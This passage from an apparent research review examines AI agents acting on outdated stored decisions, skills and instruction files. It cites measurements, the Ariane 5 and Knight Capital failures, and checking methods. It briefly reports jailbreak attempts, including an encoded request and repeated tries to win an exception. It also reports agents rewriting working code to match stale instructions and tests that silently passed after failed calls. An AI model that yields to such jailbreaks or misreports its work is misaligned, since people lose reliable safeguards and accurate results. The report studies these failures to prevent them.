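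The models in these studies are old. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of three Python libraries. Even these two scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed than on ones that hadn't. The gap was widest for the latest library versions, and the models' training cutoffs didn't explain it. Among three Qwen3.5 models, the larger ones scored higher but declined just as steeply.

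In Cipollone and colleagues' tests, telling a model which library version to write for made no measurable difference. Most wrong answers were real functions from the right library, so the code can run and pass automatic checks. They point out that an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and these errors give it no sign of one. However, they tested the models without tools or extended reasoning, and an agent that runs its code would catch some of the errors.

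### How far current documentation helps

Developers can put the current documentation in the prompt and hope the model follows it instead of what it learned in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 270 library changes and 11 models. Nearly all the models were small open ones whose training data predated most of the changes.

With only a short description of the change, the models made some use of the update in 74.64% of programs on average, and 42.55% of those programs ran. Full documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. By Ashik and colleagues' counts, the share of all programs that both used the update and ran rose from about 34% to 58%. It reached 67% when the models also had to reason step by step and check their own code against the documentation. These figures probably overstate how often the models used the update correctly,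 because a program that runs may still be wrong.

Changes to an existing function were harder for models to handle than new functions or replacements. With documentation, only 58.19% of the programs that used a modified function ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict most with what the model learned in training. The shop's new refund limit is this kind of change, since only one number in the procedure is different.

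Documentation had a smaller effect on stronger models. In Misra and colleagues' test, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%. Showing the model the error from a failed test raised the score more, to 63.4%, but the error could be very informative, as in the chart example, where it named the two new settings. A silent change produces no such error. Cipollone and colleagues found that adding a description of the function the code needed, without its name, raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Some of that gain must come from knowing what the function should do, which would help even if the library had never changed.

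*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that all of these corrections leave the old knowledge in place. It proposes further training that makes a model replace deprecated functions with current ones. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method, CURE, which trains a model on the old and new function in the same piece of code. On four small models, CURE reduced the use of deprecated functions and preserved general coding ability better than standard unlearning methods.

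This is the closest thing to deleting an entry from a model's weights. But the developer needs a list of old functions and their replacements, which the weights don't contain. The old knowledge may also still be useful, because many companies run software on old versions of a library, and a model that had unlearned those versions would write code that fails there. Keeping the list outside the model avoids this problem, because a developer can switch it off for an old project. Wang and colleagues replaced the old function's name with the new one while the model was writing and let the model fill in the rest. This fixed more than 85% of the uses of deprecated functions in every open model they tested.

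### Decisions that should stay fixed

Some decisions are meant to be hard to reopen, although so far this has looked like a defect. A bank, for example, doesn't want its staff to reconsider the rule against sharing passwords each time a caller tells a moving story.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, explains that a developer can guide a model by having it follow clear rules and decision procedures or by cultivating good judgement. Anthropic mostly chooses judgement. It argues that a model must apply broad principles to act well in situations nobody foresaw, and that a model can apply them only if it understands the reasons behind them. Rules can go wrong in such situations or when a model follows them too rigidly.

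That closely resembles the case against stale decisions. A model that knows why refunds above $100 need a manager might notice when the reason no longer applies.

Anthropic still keeps firm rules, called hard constraints, against some especially high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in. It says that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". Checking whether a model ever breaks a flat prohibition is much easier than checking whether its judgement is good.

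Firm rules also help against persistence. Suppose a model considers each request for a dangerous exception on its merits and gets it wrong 1% of the time. If its errors are independent, somebody who tries a hundred times will succeed at least once with probability

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If a model deliberates afresh each time, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a hundred chances to persuade it to make an exception. A model that doesn't reopen the question removes those chances as long as the rule holds, but it also refuses the rare request for which an exception was justified. This tradeoff is worthwhile when a wrong exception does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

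These reasons don't extend to most cached decisions. A rule to pay refunds up to $100 depends on a limit that somebody might change, while a rule against helping to build a biological weapon doesn't depend on a fact of that kind. An outdated prohibition is also usually less dangerous than an outdated permission. The shop could still train its agent to follow a firm rule of always reading the current limit before paying. The agent would then never reconsider whether to check, and the limit itself would stay outside the weights.

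Anthropic's constitution is also a dated, public text that gives reasons, although those reasons take effect through the model's weights. It is harder to judge how closely the weights match the text. Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic works it into training. Memories of ordinary software repairs made one coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests, so trained refusals can also be less firm than they look.

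### Reasoning from a safety policy before answering

A developer can also train a model to deliberate about safety instead of answering by reflex. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this with its o1 model:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the written safety policy in the prompt, and have the model reason about a request and answer it.
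3. Remove the policy from the prompt, and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer.
4. Use reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can see the policy scores the answers.

The model learns the text of the policy and how to apply it. According to OpenAI, developers using earlier methods used the policy only to judge which answers were good, and trained the model on those judgments. The model had to infer the policy from examples, much as the shop's agent has to infer the refund limit from 5,000 decisions.

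In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple code, how an adult website can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, works out that the user is trying to get around the policy, and refuses. A model that answers at once has no chance to work through these steps first.

In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 was better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and refused fewer harmless requests. Improving both is impressive because developers can usually improve one by giving up some of the other.

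But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 differs from the other models in much more than its safety training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model that developers start from. This suggests that reasoning about a policy doesn't fully replace what a model learned earlier.

More reasoning can also make results worse. When Misra and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, o1's success on their coding problems fell from 51.2% to 41.2%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 44.2% to 24.1%. In a test more relevant to safety, asking GPT-5.5 to reason step by step made it worse at spotting outdated premises in draft answers. Neither result concerns refusals, but both are reasons to doubt that longer deliberation is always safer. A model that weighs arguments can also accept a bad one.

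OpenAI's method can also leave a model with an outdated policy, because step 3 trains the policy itself into the weights. If OpenAI changes the policy, the model may reason carefully from the old version until somebody retrains it or puts the new text in the prompt. But its reasoning mentions the policy, so a reviewer might notice that the policy is out of date.

In a fair test, researchers would train one copy of a model on verdicts alone and another to reason from the written policy. They would then change one rule, put the new text in both prompts, and count how often each copy still followed the old rule. The test would also need to include users who falsely claim that a rule has changed, because a model that readily accepts a new policy may also accept a fake one.

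## Field measurements and incident reports

Researchers chose the changes in the experiments with altered tools and edited facts, so how much those results matter in practice depends on how often real tools and rules change and how often an outdated call goes through without an error. Most available measurements date from 2026 and cover public software projects, which publish their history.

### How often real interfaces reject bad input

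*SilentProbe* gives an example in which four calls to a commercial people-search service differed only in how two filters were written. All four returned the normal success code.

| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | "51,200" | 28,417 |
| vice_president | "51,200" | 0 |
| vp | "51-200" | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The service uses the word "vp" and writes ranges with a comma. The second call returned nobody, and in the third the service ignored the company size. An agent that reuses a stored call would probably get similar results if the vendor changed its vocabulary or format.

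The researchers then scored 219 altered calls to 27 vendors. What predicted an error was how the vendor had published the rule. If the interface's machine-readable description contained the rule, such as a list of allowed values, a wrong value produced an error in all 111 cases. If the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. (Both counts leave out calls that the server understood anyway.)

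Of the 111 errors, 110 came from a gateway between the researchers and the vendors that checks every call against the published description. A company could put a similar checker in front of its own tools, but it could enforce only machine-readable rules. In 2,501 public interface descriptions, 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had such a rule. Many of the rest, such as a person's name, may not need one. Still, 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

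In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried another value 11 times and never found the missing records. Adding the allowed values to the tool's definition cut silent failures for one parameter from 88 of 88 calls to 0 of 89.

These calls contained malformed or undeclared input, not usage that had once been correct. The small test in which four of five endpoints ignored an undeclared field is the closest match to the calendar experiment, because a field's old name becomes undeclared when the field is renamed. Five endpoints are too few to estimate a rate. The study also covered only cheap, read-only calls, and payment interfaces may be stricter. Its authors are affiliated with the company that runs the gateway, although the results reflect poorly on the vendors behind it.

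### How fast tools change

The Model Context Protocol has a public registry where developers list the servers that offer tools to agents. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry spanning 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of server descriptions changed. Over the full 89 days, about three quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

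This concentration makes an average rate misleading. On a typical day, 1.47% of records changed. If every change struck a server at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

$$1-(1-0.01465)^{30}\approx 35.8\%$$

That figure is three times the measured one because the same servers keep changing. A developer who used an average rate in Zhou and colleagues' certification load would make the same mistake. The average would overstate the risk for memories of most tools and greatly understate it for memories of tools that change most often.

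Rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past misses most changes. When Bharti ranked servers by past changes, the top 5% included about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and about 10% when new arrivals were counted too. An earlier change of description raised the chance of a change in the next period from 2.8% to 13.8%, but only 5% of servers had an earlier change. Bharti recommends a new check whenever the fingerprint of a description changes, plus a regular sweep of the whole registry.

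The descriptions are at most 100 characters long, and the registry doesn't record what the tools accept or do. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records. A tool can therefore change without any trace in the registry. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test that repeated the same calls to 16 servers for 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave responses that differed from their original ones, although no recorded server version had changed. Some of these differences may come from new data rather than changes in the tools' behaviour.

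Kraishan found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, software packages or network address. This is much higher than Bharti's figure because it excludes servers with a single version and covers up to eleven months. Kraishan counts 40.6% of the servers as silently changed, but that includes any reworded description under an unchanged name, so many of these changes would not affect a stored call.

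A smaller, more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved to different hosts. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the protocol doesn't notify users of them. An agent with a stored permission to send customer data to such a server would now send the data to a machine that nobody had approved.

The survey of servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* is still the better source on the tools themselves. It found that developers had modified or removed more than half of the original tools.

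### The same call under two releases

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found tool calls whose meaning had silently changed in released software. GitHub's server for agents lets an agent create a code repository by giving only its name. Version 1.4 makes the repository private by default, while version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the definition for 1.4 can correctly leave out the privacy setting, but if its call reaches a server running 1.3, the repository will be public.

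That can happen when an operator returns to an older version or runs both versions during an update. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind software that distributes requests at random. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, it produced a request for a public repository. They recorded the requests without creating anything. A call that explicitly asked for a private repository worked under both versions, but a stored call that relies on a default is risky.

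The direction of the change matters, as it did for the refund limit. A call stored under version 1.3 and replayed under 1.4 would create a private repository when the user wanted a public one, which is inconvenient but easy to fix.

Rereading a tool's definition doesn't always reveal that its behavior has changed. One release of DBHub, a database tool, let a call change data even in read-only mode, and a later release refused the same call. Kim and Kang list this among the cases where the definition shown to the agent stayed the same. Their cases are demonstrations with real releases and include no report that anyone's data became public this way.

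### What happens to skills after their release

New software releases can make skills obsolete in many places at once. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) covers 105 releases from 57 software projects, each with a set of skills written for the previous version. Every release made some lines in its set obsolete, with a median of 92. The researchers selected the releases, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary update breaks a skill. Repair was difficult even when agents had the exact list of code changes. Six leading agents had to remove the obsolete lines without touching valid ones, and they scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that combines the two aims.

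Most public skills get little maintenance. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub and found that 58.5% had fewer than five changes after their creation. Their sample leaves out skills with three or fewer recorded edits, so the share among all skills is probably higher. Most changes (83.1%) came within a week of the previous one, which fits a pattern of authors adjusting a new skill until it works and then leaving it alone. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most software engineering skills on ClawHub, a skill marketplace, had no update after their first release.

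An unedited skill may still be correct. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) provides more direct evidence of staleness, since its checking tool found skills that no longer matched their live environment.

Copying skill files makes corrections harder to spread. According to *GitSkills* (2026), 50.5% of the skill files in its collection are exact copies of another file, and people reuse skills by copying folders instead of installing them from a central source. If a refund skill's author corrects its refund limit, each copy keeps the old limit until someone updates it.

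The skills seldom include a check that might catch the problem. Huang and colleagues found steps for verifying results in 35.2% of skills and instructions for handling failures in 49.6%. These steps mostly check whether the task produced the right result, and the backup routine would pass such a check.

Surveys of the research suggest that the surrounding software rarely makes up for this. Ding and colleagues found almost no systems that retest a stored procedure when it is reused, and they call validation "the missing gate" and rollback "the rarest capability". Across 435 works, they found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing or withdrawing it. Li reviewed 124 papers and describes many skill libraries as written once and rarely versioned. Jiang and colleagues say that proactive detection of such changes is "largely absent from current systems". The three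 surveys draw on overlapping research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent surveys would be. They also include little information about what companies do in private.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects contain an instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads at the start of each session. People write many of these files, but like an agent's memory notes, they record conclusions about the project, usually without the reasons, and the agent treats those conclusions as current.

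Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on 356 projects. In 23.0% of them, the checker flagged at least one reference to code that no longer existed. It flagged only 1.27% of individual references, but the average project had about 50 references in total. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references by hand and found that 32 were stale. The checker also missed any reference that developers had added after the first version of a file, so the true share of projects could be higher or lower.

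*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) tracked 44,732 statements about file and folder locations that were correct when written. Over a median follow-up of 1.7 months, 2.6% went stale. Of the stale statements that could be dated, half went stale within 20 days. Developers corrected or removed 61% of the stale statements, usually in the same edit that moved the code. The other 39% were still there at the end, a median of 59 days after the move.

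That is better upkeep than documentation is usually known for, but company projects may do worse. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of instruction files were never edited after they were created.

Rules were less reliable than locations. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that the existing code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written. Many seem to describe the design a team wanted rather than the one it had. A guard that looks only for later changes would never flag these rules, because they misdescribed the code from the start.

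Whether a stale line in an agent's instruction file causes trouble depends on the task. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave agents 22 repair tasks with each of three real stale lines left unchanged, corrected or removed. One line, from a project called pyflow, named a test folder that had moved in July 2026, and it had remained through two later edits of the file. Agents used the outdated test command from this line in 78 of 80 runs. Another line gave an old code location that the tasks never required, and no agent went there.

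The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a benchmark of task success would show no problem. But in 19 of 40 runs with the outdated command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair ran no tests at all. The agents often passed the test output through another command, which made the failed call count as a success. They noticed this and worked around it, which took Sonnet about two extra tool calls per run. None of them corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would run into the same problem.

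Outdated conventions did more damage in Xu and Wu's experiment with 40 small projects. In 90.1% of choices, agents followed the outdated instruction file instead of the newer convention in the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI changed working code to fit the file in a quarter of its 80 runs, and all but three of those rewrites broke existing tests. Adding a sentence to the user's settings that gave existing code priority raised the share of choices matching the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. That rule suits these projects because their code was always right, but it would be a bad rule for a project whose instructions contain a new security requirement that the code doesn't yet meet.

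### Ariane 5

These measurements show how often the conditions for a stale decision arise, but not how a stale decision leads to a serious loss. The best accounts of that come from official investigations of conventional software. A case report can prove that a failure is possible and show the sequence in detail, but it can't show how common the failure is, because nobody counts the times when reuse went well and official investigations tend to follow large losses.

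The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board reported the sequence of events that July.

1. Engineers on the earlier Ariane 4 found seven values in the guidance software that might become too large for the space allotted to them. They wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, so they protected only four. They reasoned that the other three had physical limits or a large safety margin.
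2. One of the three depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, it never came close enough to matter.
3. Ariane 5 reused the software, but its horizontal speed built up about five times as fast.
4. Some 37 seconds after ignition, the value became too large. The backup guidance unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a moment later.
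5. The main computer treated an error message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The rocket broke up, and its four scientific satellites were lost with it.

The decision to leave the value unprotected was sound for Ariane 4, but it assumed a flight path that no longer applied to Ariane 5. This was hard to see from the records. The Board found no justification for the decision in the source code itself. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's requirements, so nobody had to compare it with the old assumption. The Board concluded that a ground test with the new flight path would have exposed the fault.

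The calculation was also unnecessary after Ariane 5 lifted off. It helped align the guidance unit before launch, and Ariane 4 kept it running for a while after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown.

Unlike a silent change, this one produced an error. The designers had planned for random equipment faults, where switching to a backup makes sense, but the backup ran the same software and had the same flaw. A second agent is just as poor a check on the first if both use the same skill library.

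### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission described the causes in an October 2013 order.

1. Knight's order-routing software had a function called Power Peg, which a flag in an order switched on. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and told functions like Power Peg when to stop. It didn't retest Power Peg afterwards.
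3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the old flag to switch it on. A technician installed the new code on seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.
4. When trading opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without a working count, it kept sending orders. Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades.

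Leaving the old code in place and skipping the retest seemed safe as long as no order carried the flag. Reusing the flag made that assumption false. This case is less clear-cut than Ariane 5, because keeping dead code on a trading server for nine years was careless even while the assumption held.

Knight's first response made the losses worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so incoming orders switched on Power Peg there too. Reverting to an earlier version is a common remedy for a faulty update, but it also restores whatever decisions that version contains. The same danger exists in Kim and Kang's GitHub example.

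A check that reports a problem is of little use if nobody reads the report. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 internal emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't act on them.

### Incidents with AI agents

In March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This is only partly an example of an agent reusing its own past decisions. The tool relied on information that was presumably once correct, but the wiki was not a record of the tool's earlier reasoning, and a person carried out the change.

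Other documented cases are closer to near misses. Xu and Wu found that a skill file at Supabase, a database company, still contained instructions for agents to write for version 18 of a software library for 13 days after the company had moved to version 19. For 24 days, an instruction file in the repository of OpenAI's Codex CLI contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed. The maintainers corrected both files, and Xu and Wu report no resulting damage. Similarly, the five security advisories in which Santos-Grueiro found approvals that outlasted their basis document product faults rather than losses.

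This evidence is too thin to estimate how often agents cause harm by acting on stale decisions. It is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that acts on a stale note often reports success, and the people affected may never connect a later loss with the note. Even if they investigate, an ordinary log may show only that the agent deleted a file. To identify a stale decision as the cause, they would need to know which stored note or skill the agent used, when somebody last confirmed it, and what had changed since.

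## Trials of methods that check a stored decision before using it

Software that checks a stored decision before an agent uses it needs much the same information as an investigator does after a loss. The methods researchers have tried differ mainly in what they check: the decision's age, the records it came from, the current state of what it relies on, or its results over time.

### Time limits

A time limit like the one in web caching requires no knowledge of a decision's premises, so developers can add one to any cache. Choosing the limit is harder, because the backup routine ran about once a month. With a limit of one day, the agent would never have reused the stored decision, and with a limit of one year, it would have kept deleting files for months. If changes come at random times, a decision that goes stale stays in use for about half the limit on average.

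Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, built a cache that treats questions differently depending on how quickly their answers change. They tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of questions about industrial equipment such as chillers. The software sorts each question by its wording:

| Question about | Treatment |
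|---|---|
| The present state of a machine | Never answered from the cache |
| A relative period, such as "yesterday" | Converted to dates, then treated as a fixed period |
| A fixed period | Matched only with answers for a compatible period |
| Something with no time in it | Matched by similarity of meaning |

The cache answered 36 of 80 test questions, and those answers came about 32 times as fast. But it should have treated nine of those 36 questions as new. More of the answers could be wrong, because the scoring checked whether the cache held a similar question but not whether the software retrieved the right entry.

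In one case, someone asked for the cooling load of Chillers 6 and 9 in the first week of December 2020. The cache returned an answer about a different measurement, for Chiller 6 only, in June 2020. A small model that judges matches had scored this match 0.97 out of 1. The software can't yet convert phrases like "June 2020" into dates, so it treats such questions as having no time period and probably never compared the two periods.

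These are matching errors rather than stale answers, and the trial didn't measure how often a correct match returned an outdated answer. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) comments that showing a cache is safe requires different measurements from showing that it helps. Merchant and colleagues advise treating cached answers as advisory where safety matters, with a live query as a fallback.

Their cache for the list of available tools is a better example for agents to follow. The software discards the list after 24 hours, or as soon as the tool servers' code or settings change. Caching the list cut the time to find the tools from 2.1 seconds to 0.007 seconds. The time limit is a backstop for changes elsewhere, such as a new rule at an outside service.

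### A score that adds up age and change

Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, combined age with what an agent can see. Their simulated robot rescues objects from fires, floods and high winds, which continue while its model thinks. The model therefore plans several rescues at once, and the robot works through the stored list. At each point the software compares the present situation with the one in which the model made the plan:

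$$\text{staleness}=a\,S_{\text{time}}+b\,S_{\text{robot}}+c\,S_{\text{objects}}+d\,S_{\text{hazard}}$$

The four terms measure how much time has passed, how far the robot has moved, how many objects have changed and how much the fire or flood has spread. The letters $a$ to $d$ are weights. If the total reaches 0.6, the software discards the plan and requests a new one.

Valuable objects count for more in the third term:

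$$S_{\text{objects}}=\frac{\sum_o w(o)\,\mathbb{1}[o\text{ has changed}]}{\sum_o w(o)},\qquad w(o)=1+\beta\,v(o)$$

Here $v(o)$ is the higher of the object's values at the two moments, and $\beta$ sets how strongly value affects the weights. Suppose a room holds two objects worth 5 and three worth 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The weights are then 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2. $S_{\text{objects}}$ is $6/18\approx0.33$ if one object worth 5 moves, and $2/18\approx0.11$ if one object worth 1 moves.

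A weighted total is a poor way to check a single crucial premise. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ were each 0.25, a change to every object in the room would add only 0.25 to the score, well short of 0.6. The robot could keep walking towards something that had already burned. Under Kinny and Georgeff's rule, it would replan as soon as the target disappeared. The robot has a second safeguard, a model that reviews its current action in the background and can propose a different one.

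The full system rescued 44% of the objects' value on average, compared with 25% for the best of the ordinary language-model agents, which stopped to think before each action. Some of the gain came from training, since the same small model without a stored plan rose from 25% to 35% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from GPT-5. With stored plans but no background reviewer, the system rescued 40%. Zheng and colleagues didn't run the system with the staleness score switched off, so the score's contribution is unknown.

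### Rechecking the records behind a plan

A plan can also include a list of the records it came from, as it does in PlanFence, the system in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*. In the same way, a refund routine should note which policy page its limit came from.

In the paper's example, an agent reads version 3 of a customer's order and stores a plan to ship it. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest version of the order, and ships the goods anyway. The latest plan is still the one based on version 3, because updating the order doesn't update the plan.

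In the example, the plan used version $F$ of the record, the acting agent holds version $C$, and the record's owner now holds version $H$. The agent's memory is up to date if $C=H$, but the plan is up to date only if $F=H$. Here $F$ is 3 while $C$ and $H$ are both 4, so a check that the agent's memory is up to date passes even though the plan used an old version.

PlanFence works as follows:

1. When an agent stores a plan, the application attaches the exact versions of the records it gave the agent. It doesn't ask the model what it relied on.
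2. Before an action with an outside effect, PlanFence follows these links back to the records that the developer has declared relevant. If the plan came from a review and the review came from the order, it follows both links.
3. It asks each record's owner for the current version.
4. If all three versions agree, the action goes ahead.
5. If they don't, PlanFence fetches any missing update and requests one new plan, which it checks in the same way. If that plan fails too, or any of the evidence is missing, it blocks the action.

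PlanFence was tested on 30 workflows with five agents each, in which one requirement changed after the planning stage. All 30 ended correctly with PlanFence, and none did with only a check that memory was fresh. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agent using the freshness check fetched the new requirement only after choosing its action. In a fairer version, the acting agent got the update first and chose correctly in 28 of 30 runs. All 30 still failed, because another agent later in the workflow was using the old requirement and undid the work.

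A separate test shows that the record matters more than the checking software. S-Bus, an existing checker, logs what an agent reads during a session. It caught all 30 changes when planning and acting happened in the same session, but none when a different agent inherited the plan. When the researchers gave it the versions the inherited plan was based on, it caught all 30 again.

PlanFence has to contact the owners at every protected action, even if nothing has changed. The alternative is constant synchronisation, where every change goes to every agent at once. The paper estimates the point at which the two produce equal traffic:

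$$\rho^*=\frac{\nu\,d\,(c_r+c_e)}{(N-1)\,c_h}$$

$\rho^*$ is the number of changes per action above which checking costs less than announcing changes. $\nu$ is the number of checks per action, $d$ the number of records to check, and $N$ the number of agents. One query costs $c_r+c_e$, and announcing one change to one agent costs $c_h$. With five agents, one record, one check per action, and a query that costs four times as much as an announcement to one agent, $\rho^*$ is 1, so checking costs less if there is more than one change per action.

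Measured delays over an emulated mobile network followed the same pattern. As the number of changes rose from one every four actions to sixteen per action, the delay from synchronisation went from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds per action, while PlanFence's stayed between 143 and 237. Synchronisation was as fast or faster at up to one change per action, and PlanFence was faster at four or more. Most office rules change far less often than agents act on them, so announcements would often delay a company's agents less. But announcements protect an agent only if they arrive and the software compares them with the plan's inputs.

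Checking only the declared records also saves traffic. With 128 shared records and one relevant to each action, PlanFence sent about a tenth as much data as a system that checked them all. This advantage disappeared when every record was relevant.

PlanFence can't detect a change in an input that nobody recorded or declared. In the backup case, if the agent had recorded the server's file list as an input, PlanFence would block the deletion once the company stopped renting the server, because nobody could confirm the list. But if the agent had recorded only the age of the files and the one-year rule, PlanFence would allow the deletion.

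A plan can also be wrong even when its inputs are current. In a control test where nothing changed, two of 30 recorded decisions were mistaken. If the declared inputs change constantly, work can stop altogether. With two relevant changes a second and a two-second delay for replanning, PlanFence blocked all 30 attempts.

### Testing the assumptions in a skill

Most skills already in use have no record of where they came from, so a checker has to infer their premises from the text. SkillGuard, the system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, reads a skill and lists the outside things it mentions, such as web addresses, software versions, settings and login methods. A language model then labels each mention as a dependency or incidental, and SkillGuard tests only the dependencies. For example, a version number in a comment can change without harm, but an instruction to install that exact version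 may stop working.

DriftBench measures this with 880 pairs of skills and possible changes. In 174 pairs a model invented the change, and in 107 the change came from real software releases. The other 599 are controls in which the skill remains valid. In 250 of the controls, a value changes but the skill doesn't depend on it.

A checker that skipped the labelling step and tested every value raised false alarms in 40% of cases and found 30% of the harmful changes. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls. With the best of five models, it found 76% of the harmful changes and every alarm was correct, while with the weakest it found 24%. The choice of model had little effect on false alarms.

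In these tests SkillGuard received a description of each change, which made the task easier. In a more realistic study, the researchers gave it 49 real skills and let it look for changes in public sources such as software registries. They had already determined which skills were stale:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stale skills | 12 | 10 |
| Sound skills | 2 | 25 |

The researchers later decided that the two apparent false alarms were real changes too, although they kept the original figures. An alarm from SkillGuard is therefore well worth investigating, but the absence of one is much less informative, because SkillGuard missed nearly half of the stale skills.

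In one breakdown of the results, SkillGuard found all the changes to web addresses and version numbers. It found 60% to 67% of changes to settings, data formats and deprecated functions. It would probably miss the calendar service's switch to counting months from zero, unless the change appeared in a source it could read. It could in principle check a refund limit on a company's internal page, but somebody would have to connect it to that page.

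Naming the failed assumption helps a model repair a stale skill. When the researchers told a model only that skills were stale, it repaired 10% of them in one attempt. When they also gave it the assumption that had failed and where it appeared in the text, it repaired 78%. With a plain description of the change, and without SkillGuard's record, it repaired 60%. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the model what had changed, and the further gain from 60% to 78% could be due to chance.

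A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone. That is a reasonable test for a version number, but it does little to show whether the skill works. The repair failed in all three cases examined in which a login method had changed. Such changes usually require new steps instead of a new value.

### Checks before and after each step

SkillGuard examines a skill between uses. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) instead puts checks inside the workflow, so they run while the agent works on a website. Each step has up to three versions: program code, a written procedure, and a short statement of the step's purpose. One check runs before each step and another runs after it.

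If the code fails its checks, the agent tries the written procedure, and if that fails, it works from the statement of purpose. Suppose a step clicks the third button on a page to open a new issue, and a redesign moves the button. The code fails, but the agent can still follow "open a new issue" without abandoning the rest of the workflow. This resembles compiler deoptimisation applied to one step at a time. In muscle-mem, by contrast, a failed check returns the whole task to the agent.

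El Hattami and colleagues tested this on real software updates. Three systems learned 180 tasks on version 15 of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then attempted the same tasks on later versions. The table shows their success on version 18.

| System | Starting fresh on version 18 | Reusing what it learned on version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
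| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The first two systems put earlier experience into the model's prompt as text, without checking it, and performed worse as a result. SKILL.nb avoided this loss, but its old workflows didn't raise its success rate either, so the case for keeping them after the update depends on whether they saved time or money.

In another test, on 258 harder tasks with no version change, removing the checks lowered SKILL.nb's success rate from 38.4% to 32.6%. The rate at which updates to its workflows broke something that had worked rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. This suggests that the checks help in general, but the GitLab test didn't include a run without them, so they may not account for all of SKILL.nb's resistance to the new version.

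The new GitLab versions changed page layouts but not what users wanted or were allowed to do. A check on the page can't detect a rule change that leaves the page the same. Falling back to a more general version of the step helps only if that version is still right. If the written procedure contains the old $100 limit, the agent will still apply that limit after falling back.

### Repairing and retiring skills by their results

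Some systems keep using a skill until there is evidence that it has stopped working. The detectors based on likelihood ratios do this for one memory at a time, while other systems maintain a whole library.

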